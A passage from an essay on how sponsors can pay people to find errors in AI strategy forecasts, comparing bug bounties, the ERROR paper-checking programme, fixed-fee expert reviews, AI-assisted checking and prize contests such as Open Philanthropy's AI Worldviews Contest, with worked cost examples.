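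Maillart and colleagues also found that programmes with twice as many hunters received slightly more than twice as many valid flaws. By comparison, a sponsor gets about 20% more from doubling the pay. The finding about hunters is only a correlation, as popular programmes may have more flaws to find, but it led Maillart and colleagues to recommend recruiting new people over trying to keep those who had already done well. They also suggest drawing attention to major updates, perhaps with temporarily higher rewards.

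Sridhar and Ng, using more data, found no clear evidence that new programmes take reports away from existing ones. They did confirm that older programmes receive fewer valid reports. A programme older than three-quarters of the others received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than one older than only a quarter of them.

### The checker's choice

A checker deciding whether to look for a deep flaw compares it with the best other use of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small errors pay $100 an hour. A deep flaw would take 40 hours of work, with a 25% chance of success. The checker gives up 40 × $100 = $4,000 to look for it and gets paid one time in four, so the deep flaw has to pay

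$4,000 / 0.25 = $16,000.

In general, the payment must be at least w × h / p, where w is what the checker can earn per hour elsewhere, h is the number of hours, and p is the chance of being paid. At exactly $16,000, the checker would expect to earn the same from either task, but most people would want more because three times out of four they would get nothing for a week's work. Small changes in the assumptions change the minimum payment a lot.

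| Change to the example | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| None | $16,000 |
| A specialist needs 20 hours and succeeds half the time | $4,000 |
| A less skilled checker succeeds 10% of the time | $40,000 |
| One equally good rival is also looking, and only the first finder gets paid | about $18,300 |
| The judge wrongly rejects one valid report in five | $20,000 |
| Small errors pay $50 an hour | $8,000 |

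The table helps to explain Google's results. If the reward for a deep flaw goes from $5,000 to $15,000, the less skilled checker and the one in the original example still stay away, but a specialist with a 40% chance of success, who needs $10,000, starts looking. A few strong people change what they do, while the number of participants stays the same. When an increase crosses the threshold for several specialists at once, reports can rise from almost none to several, which is a very large elasticity. A typo that a checker notices in passing takes only a few minutes to report, so paying $200 for it instead of $100 brings in mostly the same reports.

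The last row matters because a sponsor can make deep flaws more attractive by paying less for small ones. This costs nothing, and AI has made it more urgent. If an AI system lets a checker earn $300 an hour from small errors, the sponsor has to pay $48,000 for the deep flaw in the example to make finding it as attractive.

Google has moved in this direction. In spring 2026 it raised the top reward for its Android programme from $1 million to $1.5 million and cut most standard payments for its Chrome browser (Paganini 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). SecurityWeek reported that some Chrome rewards are now a tenth of what they were. Google's reason was that AI had made it easy to find variants of known flaws and to write long reports about them. By October, Google had suspended most of its open-source programme until 2027 because of invalid automated reports (Poireault 2026, *Google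 Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). That programme was one of the two comparison programmes in the 2024 study.

### What carries over to written analysis

The way bug bounties scale payment with severity probably carries over best to AI strategy analysis. A sponsor with $20,000 to spend on errors in a forecast should offer most of it for one serious error. The evidence on freshness also applies, because a forecast has fewer places where errors can go unnoticed than a large software system, and it gains no new ones until the author revises it. A bounty that runs for a few weeks after publication and reopens for each major revision would probably find most of the errors that a permanent one would.

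Errors in AI strategy analysis are often much harder to prove than software flaws. A software hunter can show that a flaw exists by using it, and Paganini writes that Google now prefers short reports that contain little more than such a demonstration. A critic who finds a wrong formula in a spreadsheet can do the same. But a critic who argues that a forecaster chose the wrong model for computing power can only try to persuade the judge. If the judge accepts only half of the sound criticisms of this kind, the $16,000 in the example becomes $32,000. Even in software, hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues rated slow responses and disappointing rewards as the worst problems in their work.

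The sponsor can attract checkers cheaply by making payment more predictable. Google publishes maximum rewards, and a hunter who has dealt with the company before can guess how much of the maximum to expect. A checker answering a one-off bounty on a forecast can't make that estimate. The sponsor could promise a minimum payment for any serious error, name the judge in advance and commit to a decision date.

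Paying only the first finder also works less well for AI strategy analysis than for software, where duplicate reports usually point to the same fault in the code and the company can tell. Two critics may both attack a forecast's assumption about computing power, one with better data and the other with a better argument. A sponsor could pay whoever reports first for the objection and the other for whatever their report adds.

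The biggest difference from software is that strategy analysis has no comparable group of professional bounty hunters. Google paid 632 people from 68 countries in 2023. Akgul and colleagues had income figures for 115 hunters in their main survey, of whom 12 earned at least $75,000 a year from bounties. These professionals can move to a new target within days and reuse their skills. The people best able to find a deep flaw in an AI forecast mostly have jobs as researchers or forecasters, and a bounty has to draw them away from other work. There would therefore be fewer specialists for a higher reward to attract, at least at first, and a sponsor should not expect anything like the elasticity of 7.24 from Google's top tier.

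Software companies compete for flaws with brokers, who offer far more than bounty programmes for certain flaws and so push up the price of the most dangerous ones. Sponsors of AI strategy analysis mostly don't face this competition, because few people would pay for an unpublished error in a report on AI policy.

Recognition may also be worth more to checkers in a small research field, where the judges and readers are often their future colleagues. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a software company choosing its bounties. In the model, each extra dollar's worth of recognition lets the company cut its cash reward for a severe flaw by 50 cents. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, so it is a reason to publish the names of successful checkers but not a guide to how much a sponsor can cut their cash rewards.

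The break-even formula also shows when a bounty is a poor choice. In the previous section's invented forecast, a decisive flaw had only a 10% chance of existing. A checker who would find it half the time has a 5% chance of being paid, so 40 hours of work at $100 an hour would require an $80,000 bounty. The funder could afford this, since a proven flaw was worth $1.5 million to it and one checker's search would cost it $4,000 on average. But few researchers will give up a week for a 5% chance of being paid, however large the prize. The funder could instead pay the $4,000 as a fee, which costs the same on average and guarantees the checker's income but gives the checker less reason to look hard.

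## Paying experts to check one document

When the odds of finding a serious error are low, a sponsor can pay a chosen expert a fixed fee for a full check, plus a bonus for any errors found. The University of Bern's ERROR programme pays for checks of published papers this way and is probably the closest existing model for checking a strategy report.

The fee makes the work less of a gamble. In the invented forecast, a checker who wanted $4,000 for a week's work and had a 5% chance of success needed an $80,000 bounty. With a fixed fee, the bonus only has to cover the rest:

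bonus = ($4,000 − fee) / 0.05.

A $3,000 fee lowers the bonus to $20,000, and a $3,500 fee lowers it to $10,000. The sponsor still pays $4,000 on average.

A $20,000 bonus is too small to make the checker work hard, though. Suppose a lazy checker takes the $3,000 fee and skims the forecast for five hours, with almost no chance of finding the flaw. Working the other 35 hours would cost the checker $3,500 in time and add only $1,000 (5% of $20,000) to the expected bonus. The bonus would have to reach $70,000 to cover the cost of those extra hours. So the sponsor should pay the fee only for a report that shows what the checker did, and should pick someone whose reputation would suffer from a careless report.

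### How ERROR runs a review

The psychologists Malte Elson, of the University of Bern, and Ruben Arslan, then in Leipzig, launched ERROR in February 2024, according to Horizons' *Peer review* (2024). They want to learn which errors published research contains, how common they are and whether looking for them is worth the money. The university gave them 250,000 Swiss francs to spend by January 2028 (a franc is worth slightly more than a dollar), and they plan to review about 100 papers.

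According to the University of Bern's project outline, *ERROR*, staff first choose papers that are important or worth replicating, which in practice has mostly meant highly cited work in psychology. They then ask the authors to take part and share their data, code and study materials. Elson explains in *The ERROR project* that checkers often cannot get the data and code any other way, and that other researchers would be less likely to tolerate the project if it reviewed people against their will.

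Next, the staff look for a checker with the right technical skills and no conflict of interest. The checker examines the data, code, statistics and citations, while the staff pass messages between checker and author. A third researcher, the recommender, weighs the checker's report and the author's reply, decides how severe the errors are and recommends what the author should do about them. ERROR publishes all of these documents.

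The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific ERRORs* gives the fees, in Swiss francs:

| Who | Fixed payment | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Up to 1,000 | Up to 2,500, depending on the scale of the errors |
| Author | 250 for taking part and sharing data | Up to 250 if the checker finds few errors |

One reader of Elson's account worried that an author could plant a mistake, tip off a friend and split the bonus. Elson replied that the author would have to hide the error and then hope that the paper became influential, for a few thousand francs. ERROR also bars authors from nominating their own papers or choosing their checkers. A strategy report might go to a checker within weeks of its completion, so the wait for a paper to become influential would not deter anyone, and the rule about choosing checkers would matter more.

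### What the checkers found

The first review covered a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa, on how to set up experiments that measure people's ability to stop themselves from acting. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack of Stanford University, concentrated on the paper's literature review, which concluded that about 40% of such studies used unsuitable settings. In The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, he and Wessel write that the review uncovered a coding mistake in one figure, some overlooked papers and some wrongly copied values, none of which affected the results.

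Poldrack had checked only 10% of the papers in the literature review. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all of them, and they found more mistakes but also made some new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error somewhere without noticing. The journal's editor decided the errors did not need a correction.

Another review had a bigger result. In 2018 Eric Hehman and colleagues had reported that Black Americans make up a disproportionate share of the people police kill in regions where White residents show more implicit racial prejudice on a psychological test, even after allowing for demographic differences between regions. Will Lowe, the checker, reanalysed the data. According to *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*, the problem was that they had measured disproportion as a difference between two percentages.

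To see why that matters, suppose that in two regions the Black share of people killed by police is twice the Black share of the population. If Black people make up 5% of one region and 20% of the other, the differences are 5 points and 20 points, although the disproportion is the same. Anything that varies with the size of the Black population can then look like a cause of police killings. When Lowe used a model that dealt with this better, the link with racial prejudice was no longer significant. A separate link, with a test of how readily people associate Black faces with weapons, remained significant. The recommender called the problem a major error affecting a core conclusion and advised the authors to seek a correction.

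The authors discussed the verdict openly, and ERROR (2025) shared their posts along with many admiring replies. This suggests that publicly finding errors in someone's work need not ruin their reputation, at least when they volunteered for the check.

Lowe found an error in a modelling choice, the kind that matters most in strategy analysis. The sponsor of a strategy report should explicitly ask for this kind of criticism, because checkers interpret the job differently. Poldrack said he was not trying to pick apart the paper's design and interpretation, only to see whether Wessel had correctly done what he said he had done. A checker who took this approach to a timeline forecast might confirm every sum and never ask whether the forecast used the right curve.

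### Consent, speed and cost

By July 2025, 17 months after it began, ERROR had published four reviews, and only the one of Hehman's paper had found a major error. To reach 100 reviews by January 2028, it would have to finish more than three a month, up from about one every four months.

The main obstacle is that few authors take part. In the project's early days, Pesquisa FAPESP reported that two had declined. By late 2024, only 17 of the 134 selected papers (13%) had authors who had agreed to take part. The Publication Plan mentions other obstacles. Some authors have lost their data or say that the law forbids sharing it, and few suitable checkers are free of conflicts of interest. Some potential checkers may also hesitate to criticise more senior colleagues.

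One major error in four reviews is weak evidence about published research in general, because so few authors volunteered. Authors who suspect a problem are probably less likely to agree to a review, so the true rate could be higher. Wessel had known Elson since college and discussed with him which paper to submit. Wessel wanted one he had written alone, so that no former student would share the blame while looking for a permanent job.

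At the maximum rates in the fee table, a review costs 1,500 francs for a clean paper (1,000 for the checker and 500 for the author) and 3,750 for a paper with a major error. If a quarter of papers have major errors and the rest are clean, the average is about 2,060 francs per review, or about 8,250 per major error. Four reviews are far too few to make that figure reliable, and it leaves out staff time, which may well cost more than the fees. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues say they also want to count the cost of not checking, including grants for new research that builds on a flawed paper.

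Even several times that price would be cheap for a funder with millions of dollars depending on a forecast. Consent should also be easier to get, because the grant agreement can provide for the check before the work begins and require the author to hand over spreadsheets and code. A sponsor without this power over the author can still have a checker examine the published text, but Herndon's experience shows how much can depend on getting the working file.

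Reports from think tanks and campaign groups may need paid expert checks more than journal articles do, because they can shape laws without passing through peer review. ERROR shared an article arguing that EU rules on reusing and recycling clothes may rest on a 2017 report in which a non-governmental organisation added $460 billion instead of subtracting it. ERROR selects from journals and preprint servers, so it would not normally check such a report.

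### Open calls for errors

An author can also offer money to any reader who finds a mistake. Arslan did this with his own papers years before he helped start ERROR. His first published paper had a typo in its title, and several later ones needed corrections. He first tried an anonymous online form, which brought in one good report. Arslan (2018) then announced that he would pay readers who found errors.

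| Error | Payment |
|---|---|
| Typo or missing citation | A beer |
| Analysis that does not run as supplied | €10 |
| Reasonable change to the analysis that substantially alters an estimate | €20 |
| Coding error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion | €50 |
| Better statistical method that leads to a different conclusion | €100 |
| Coding error that changes a conclusion | €200 |
| Coding error that changes the main conclusion in the abstract | €400 |

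Arslan's bug bounty offered each person up to €760 from a total budget of €2,500. Errors in preprints earn more than errors in published papers because, as he explains in *Bug Bounty Program*, he would rather fix them before publication. This rule is sensible for strategy reports too. It is unclear how many errors the bounty has caught.

Arslan pays at least twice as much for a coding error that overturns a conclusion as for a better method that overturns it. He says the amounts partly reflect how objectively he thinks he can settle each kind of claim, so that neither side is tempted to haggle. That makes sense for an author who judges reports on his own work, but in strategy analysis it would offer the least money for the errors that matter most. ERROR has a recommender to settle such disputes, so it can pay in full for a criticism like Lowe's.

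The computer scientist Donald Knuth has run the most famous open call of this kind. For decades he has sent a cheque for $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books. By 2001 he had written more than 2,000 cheques, worth more than $8 each on average. Many people frame them instead of cashing them, because a cheque from Knuth is a mark of honour among programmers. His books have also had devoted readers for half a century, many of whom work through the exercises line by line. Few AI strategy reports have readers like that, and most are out of date within a year or two.

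Open calls have also covered benchmarks, the sets of test questions used to measure what AI systems can do. In January 2025, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, and then ran a bug bounty on it. The exam shrank from 3,000 questions at launch to 2,500, partly because its makers also removed questions that a web search could answer. That July, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology. The exam's makers put the figure nearer 18%, which still means the bounty missed many errors.

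A sponsor who hires an expert can specify which premises to check. Under an open bounty, readers check whatever interests them, so the duller parts of a document may get no attention. An open bounty can still be a cheap supplement, particularly after the expert has finished.

### What pay changes in journal review

Academic journals have tested whether paying reviewers improves their work, but most of the evidence is about speed. In one experiment, summarised in *Duration and quality of the peer review process*, the median time to a first response fell from 90 days to 70 when the journal paid, and the share of responses that took more than six months fell from 16% to 1%. The experimenters could not compare the quality of the reports.

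Later results are less impressive. *When peer review drags on* reports that in some pilot programmes more reviewers accepted invitations when offered money, but that payment shortened the process only marginally. In a trial published in 2025, the journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered some reviewers $250. Those reviewers were somewhat more likely to deliver a review and took about a day less, and the editors noticed no difference in quality. *The Biomedical Publications Industry Must Change* reports that *Pathogens and Immunity* pays $50 for a review that arrives on time and gets a first decision to authors in a median of 14 days. The journal had no unpaid comparison group, so its speed may have other causes.

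So money seems to help editors find willing reviewers, but there is little sign that it makes reviewers better at finding errors. However, the paid reviewers at these journals did the same task as before, reading a manuscript and commenting on it, usually without opening the data. ERROR pays for a different and longer job. Wessel compared ordinary peer review to having a passer-by comment on your outfit, and ERROR to having someone comment on you naked.

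The job also takes more time than most fees cover. Wessel suggested that a postdoctoral researcher earning $58,000 a year (about $28 an hour) might look for errors in a prominent paper for $1,000. That fee covers 36 hours at the postdoc's rate, but only ten hours for a specialist who charges $100 an hour, which is not much time to rebuild someone else's forecasting model. A sponsor who wants an established forecaster to do this would probably have to pay several times ERROR's fee.

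### Why AI systems should check first

As with a bounty, the sponsor should run AI systems first and pay the expert only for errors the systems miss. For some errors, automatic checking is already routine. A program called DORIS searched 15,725 tables from economics journals for misreported statistical tests. In 14.8% of the articles, it found at least one error that changed whether a main result was statistically significant, according to an abstract from the Peer Review Congress. Only 1.2% of the errors it reported were false alarms.

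Language models can look for a much wider range of errors, but the results depend heavily on the test. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, used 83 papers containing 91 real errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found about 21% of them, and only about 6% of its reports matched a known error. Newer models did far better in Litvak's test, probably partly because models had improved. But Litvak had planted the errors, and planted errors may be easier to find than ones that authors and reviewers had missed. False alarms were also much rarer when Bianchi and colleagues limited GPT-5 to objective mistakes.

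Sorting false alarms from real errors takes time. At five minutes each, the comments that Litvak's best system made on a single paper would take a person more than four hours to check, which would cost over $400 at $100 an hour. Volunteers at The Black Spatula Project use AI models to search papers for errors and human experts to verify what the models find. The project is named after a 2024 study of toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchenware, in which a multiplication error made a safe dose look ten times smaller than it was.

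For a strategy report, the author knows why each number is there and can usually sort the comments fastest, but may dismiss awkward ones too readily. The sponsor should therefore keep a dated copy of everything the AI systems wrote, including the comments the author rejected.

The expert then receives the corrected report and a list of confirmed errors, and earns a bonus only for errors not on the list. The sponsor should also pay if the expert proves that a rejected comment was right. Otherwise, a sponsor with hundreds of unsorted comments could claim to have known about almost anything the expert found. Experts will use AI systems themselves, and there is little point in forbidding it. If the sponsor has already run the best available models, an expert who only runs them again will earn nothing. Hiring one expert also spares the sponsor the flood of AI-written submissions that an open call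 can attract.

It is less clear how well the models judge whether an assumption is reasonable. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate social science research (its target is about $450 on average), is comparing GPT-5 Pro with its human evaluators on the same papers. According to *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, one aim is to learn whether the model is better at some tasks, such as spotting mathematical errors, than at others, such as judging a paper's relevance to the real world. Until there are good results on this, a sponsor should have both the models and a paid person examine the assumptions.

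### Paying for a report that finds nothing

A sponsor who pays experts a base fee may spend thousands of dollars and learn of no errors. A bounty would cost nothing in that case except the staff time spent on bad reports, so it looks like the better deal if the sponsor only wants a list of errors.

But an unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret. Arslan's anonymous form brought in one report, and nobody could tell whether his papers had few errors or hardly anyone had opened the files. When an expert has spent a week on the key premises and found nothing, the sponsor at least knows that somebody looked. Elson told Pesquisa FAPESP that authors could also use a clean report to tell people, "They checked my work and it's fine."

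How much a clean report should reassure readers depends on how likely the checker was to find a serious error if there was one. Readers who heard only that Poldrack had found nothing serious could easily overrate his review, because he had checked only a tenth of the papers in the literature review. Wessel's trainees later found more mistakes in the rest.

The sponsor should therefore specify the contents of a clean report as carefully as the bonus. For each key premise, the expert could state which files they opened, which numbers they recalculated, which alternative assumptions they tried and how far the conclusion moved. They should also list what they did not check. An expert who can't provide these details has not earned the full fee. In the invented forecast, a useful clean report would say that the doubling time stayed below five and a half months under each of four reasonable curves,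 and that the expert had not examined whether computing power would limit progress. The sponsor would then know which premise to pay someone else to check.

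## Running a prize contest for critiques

Hiring an expert works best when the sponsor knows which premises to check and who could check them. A sponsor who knows neither can offer a prize for the best critique and see who enters. Because the judges compare entries with one another, they can also reward objections that the sponsor's list of key premises doesn't cover. But most entrants earn nothing, so the sponsor has to make entering worth the effort despite that risk.

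### How large the prize must be

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, model a sponsor who invites a group of people to look for one thing, such as a software flaw. Each person knows their own cost of searching and decides whether to search. Everyone who searches has the same chance of finding the flaw, whatever the others do. If several people find it, the sponsor pays the whole prize to one of them, chosen at random.

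People search if their cost is below a cut-off:

cut-off = prize × chance that somebody finds the flaw / expected number of searchers.

All searchers are equally likely to win, so each one's chance of winning is the chance of success divided by the number of searchers. Someone whose cost is exactly at the cut-off expects to break even. A larger prize raises the cut-off, and more rivals lower it.

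If the sponsor invites a very large crowd, only the people with the lowest costs search, and the formula becomes simpler. Call the lowest cost c, the prize V, the chance that the flaw exists f, and each searcher's chance of finding an existing flaw q. The expected number of searchers, k, then solves

k = (f × V / c) × (1 − e^(−qk)).

The last bracket is the chance that at least one searcher finds an existing flaw. Multiplying both sides by c shows that searchers keep joining until their combined costs equal the sponsor's expected payout.

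Suppose a forecast has a 50% chance of containing a serious error, each searcher would find it 30% of the time, and a search costs $500.

| Prize | Expected searchers | Chance of finding an error that exists | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| $4,000 | 1.3 | 31% | $630 |
| $5,000 | 2.9 | 58% | $1,460 |
| $10,000 | 9.4 | 94% | $4,700 |
| $20,000 | 20 | over 99% | $9,970 |

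Nobody enters for less than $3,333, because even a searcher without rivals wins only 15% of the time (50% × 30%) and needs that much to cover the $500 cost of searching ($500 / 0.15). A $3,000 prize therefore attracts no entries. Doubling the prize from $5,000 to $10,000 helps a lot, but doubling it again helps very little.

On these numbers, a prize is no cheaper than hiring people. Three checkers at $500 each would cost $1,500 and find an existing error 66% of the time, slightly more often than a $5,000 prize, which has about the same expected cost. The prize is better only if the sponsor can't tell who is good at this kind of work or whether a hired checker is trying.

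Real contests on strategy analysis will do worse than the figures in the table. If the judge recognises only half of the correct critiques, the smallest prize that attracts anyone rises to $6,667, and a $10,000 prize gives the sponsor a 58% chance, rather than 94%, of learning about an existing error. The model also assumes that each search is independent, but ten forecasters who learned the subject from the same few reports are likely to overlook the same errors.

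### Paying only for a real flaw, or paying the best entry

Gersbach and colleagues also work out the best prize for a sponsor who gains W from learning about the flaw. For a large crowd and a flaw that may not exist, it is

V = W × c × ln(fqW / c) / (fqW − c).

In the invented forecast from earlier sections, there was a 10% chance that a decisive flaw existed, and finding it was worth $1.5 million to the funder. A checker who searched for a week, at a cost of $4,000, would find an existing flaw half the time. The formula gives a prize of about $248,000. Roughly six people would search, and together they would find an existing flaw 95% of the time. The funder would have less than a 10% chance of paying the prize, so the expected cost is about $23,000.

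But each of the six would have a 1.6% chance of winning, and few people would give up a week for that. The funder could instead guarantee $23,000 to the best entry, whether or not anyone finds a decisive flaw. In the model, this attracts the same six people and gives each about a one in six chance. Most real contests work this way. However, entrants now have to write the most impressive critique, which may not be the same as finding the flaw, and the funder pays in full even when the forecast is sound.

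### One prize or several

If a contest aims to find one particular flaw, putting a fixed budget into a single prize gives the best chance of success. A second prize is paid only if at least two people find the flaw, so it gives people less reason to start looking than the same money added to the first prize.

A single prize can still be worse for the sponsor, who also cares about how much it pays out. In one of Gersbach and colleagues' examples, there are two possible searchers and the discovery is worth twice the prize money. A single prize leads to success 89% of the time. Splitting the money 75/25 between a first and second prize lowers that to 84%, but the sponsor often keeps the second prize and ends up about 8% better off. If the sponsor can also choose the total, a smaller single prize does just as well as the split.

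The best way to divide the prize money changes when entrants choose how hard to work, not just whether to enter. Moldovanu and Sela found in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001) that a sponsor who wants the most total effort should offer only a first prize if each extra hour of work is no more of a burden to entrants than the last. If each extra hour is more of a burden, several prizes can be better. The second case probably fits strategy analysis, because most potential critics have jobs and would be writing in the evenings. They may also dislike risk, which neither model allows for.

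A sponsor usually wants to find more than one flaw. In a contest on a long report, different entrants might find a weak growth model, a neglected policy response and a bad definition. Several smaller prizes would attract people who have noticed a single real problem, while one large prize would attract people hoping to find the decisive objection.

### How many people to invite

Adding competitors gives more people a chance to find the flaw, but it makes each of them less likely to win and so less willing to search. Gersbach and colleagues show that the second effect can outweigh the first. In an example in which most people find the search burdensome, inviting four people instead of two lowers the chance of success from 31% to 29%. This can't happen when the flaw is hard enough to find, as deep flaws in strategy analysis usually are, because each competitor's rivals are then unlikely to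 find it.

A contest may fail to find an error even if it invites an unlimited number of people. In one example, the cheapest search costs a quarter of the prize and succeeds half the time. The chance that someone succeeds is then 48% with ten people invited and 74% with a hundred, and it never exceeds 80%. Inviting more people brings the chance close to 100% only if some of them would search at no cost to themselves, for instance because they enjoy it. A sponsor should therefore advertise the contest where people already argue about the subject for fun.

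*Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) studies how to buy an innovation from competing suppliers whose effort nobody can verify. It finds that, for a wide range of contests, the buyer should invite only two suppliers and have each bid by naming the prize it wants, handicapping the stronger one if they are unequal. With more competitors, each supplier has less reason to invest.

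*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 software contests on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. Extra rivals made everyone try less hard, but they also made an exceptional solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more on routine problems. It was smaller when nobody knew which approach would work, and there the better chance of an exceptional entry outweighed it. Finding what is wrong with a theory of AI progress is close to this uncertain kind of problem, so an open contest makes sense. Rechecking a spreadsheet is routine, so one or two hired people will do it better.

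Hiring an expert before running a contest can discourage people from entering. In the $5,000 example, suppose an expert with a 50% chance of finding the error, if there is one, has already looked and found nothing. The chance that there is an error falls from 50% to 33%, and the smallest prize that attracts anyone rises from $3,333 to $5,000, so nobody has a reason to enter. The sponsor then has to raise the prize, guarantee a payment to the best entry, or plant an error so that entrants know there is one to find.

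### The Future Fund's published thresholds

In September 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered far larger prizes than anyone else has for critiques of AI strategy analysis. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, said that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgement calls that outsiders had not examined enough, and that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund published its estimates and the changes to them that it would pay for. It used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean, roughly, AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

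| Claim | The fund's estimate | Pays $500,000 for moving it to | Pays $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it will destroy humanity or most of its future potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

From thresholds like these, a critic can work out how strong an argument has to be. To move the fund from 20% down to 10%, an entrant needed evidence 2.25 times as likely if AGI were not coming by 2043 as if it were. To move it from 20% up to 45% or 75%, an entrant needed evidence 3.3 or 12 times as likely, respectively, if AGI were coming by then as if it were not. Beckstead also named the reports he relied on and wrote that revising the probabilities in one of them would probably change his mind, so entrants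 could see which premises his view depended on.

The obvious weakness was that the fund had to pay up to $1.5 million when it admitted it was wrong. To reassure entrants, it arranged for a panel of superforecasters, chosen by the company Good Judgment, to read some entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. The fund also offered smaller prizes and guaranteed that it would award at least six of them. But it did not promise to read every entry, explain its decisions or hear appeals.

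Nobody found out whether this would have worked, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, about seven weeks after the announcement. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. People who had spent weeks on an entry lost their chance of payment regardless of its quality. A sponsor can remove this risk by depositing the prize money with a third party before announcing the contest, and entrants would be sensible to ask an unfamiliar sponsor to do so.

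### Open Philanthropy's 135 essays

Three other contests from the same period did pay their winners.

| Contest | Entries | Entries that won money | Total prizes | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, 2022 | 341 | 31 | $120,000 | about $350 |
| GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest, 2022 | 49 | 49 | $99,500 | about $2,030 |
| Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | about $1,670 |

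Open Philanthropy (2023), the funder now called Coefficient Giving, described its contest as the successor to the Future Fund's and hoped that people would submit work they had started for the earlier contest. Each essay had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrives by 2070. Averaged over all entries, the prize money would pay for about 17 hours of work per entry at $100 an hour.

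Open Philanthropy paid for the best essays instead of setting thresholds. Under its *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023), the judges were its own staff and contractors. They scored each essay from 0 to 10 on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, which counted for two-thirds of the total, and on how well it clarified the underlying concepts, which counted for one-third. The rules also banned essays written by AI, which would be hard to enforce now, and disqualified any entry that "disparages or injures the reputation or goodwill" of the sponsor. The last clause is probably standard legal wording, but it is odd in a contest for criticism.

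Scoring essays by how much they change judges' beliefs makes the results depend heavily on who the judges are. The judges' estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. An argument that halves the odds moves a judge at 45% down 16 points, to 29%, but moves a judge at 10% down only about 5 points, to about 5%. Schukraft (2023) acknowledged in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

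The two first prizes of $50,000 went to an argument that financial markets were not expecting AI to transform the economy within 30 years, and to a rebuttal of the idea that human evolution shows AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow our ability to control it. Three other winning entries argued that AI systems are very unlikely to pretend to share their trainers' goals, that training AI to imitate people is probably safe, and that a proper treatment of uncertainty changes the usual estimate of AI risk. The sixth estimated the chance of an AI takeover by comparing it with past events.

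When readers asked what had changed, Schukraft replied that the winning essays, taken together, had not moved the judges' views very much. That may mean the judges' views were already sound, the essays weren't good enough, or the judges were stubborn, and the contest results don't show which. Several winning essays made more than one claim, and Schukraft wrote that the judges found some claims much more convincing than others, but Open Philanthropy did not say which. One reader complained that nobody else could build on the results without knowing this.

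The funder thought the best recent challenge to its views on AI had come from outside the contest. It gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters and specialists debated existential risks.

It is too early to judge whether the essays were right, because their main claims concern decades that have barely begun. The essay on markets has held up least well. It was about what investors expected in early 2023, which is evidence about AI only if investors knew better than other people. In Todd's scoring of more recent predictions, superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected too little progress, so trusting the average opinion looks riskier than it did. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also points to an earlier date, although it is only a forecast. The other essays mostly concern how advanced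 AI will behave. A sponsor who wanted to learn from them now could pay someone to compare their premises with the evidence since 2023.

### What the criticism contest rewarded

The Criticism and Red Teaming Contest asked for critiques of effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. "Red teaming" means attacking your own side's work to find its weak points. The Effective Altruism Forum hosted the contest, and the entries included philosophical arguments and spreadsheets.

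One of the contest's three top prizes, worth $20,000, went to Jennifer Lin for her critique of a report by Ajeya Cotra that forecast when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computing power of AI systems with that of brains and evolution. Lin questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 would become generally intelligent if developers simply made them larger. She also pointed out that Cotra's upper estimate assumed developers could search efficiently through a set of designs that included a successful one, although nobody knew how to specify such a set. In the severity scale's terms, Lin argued that a key premise lacked support but did not show that it was false. The judges praised her for attacking central assumptions but wished she had told decision-makers what to believe in the meantime.

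Lin's review might well not have qualified for a bounty, because she hadn't proved that Cotra's date was wrong. It could win a prize in the contest because the judges only had to decide that it was among the most useful entries.

The judges gave only a $1,000 honourable mention to one entry whose effect on funding they already knew. Three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, was wrong to assume that the benefits of treating children for parasitic worms stay constant over the years. GiveWell had replied that making the correction earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million of grants. The judges cited this reply but questioned how the researchers had modelled the fading of the benefits. GiveWell later said that the correction would probably cut its estimate of the treatment's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and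 gave the institute another $20,000. The $25,000 winner was a rebuilt version of GiveWell's whole model, though the judges were unsure whether it should change any recommendation.

Judges rarely have an estimate like GiveWell's when they choose winners, so a sponsor could hold back perhaps a third of the prize money and award it a year later to the entries that turned out to matter. A later prize would also encourage entrants to follow up on their criticism.

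### GiveWell's contest for critiques of its spreadsheets

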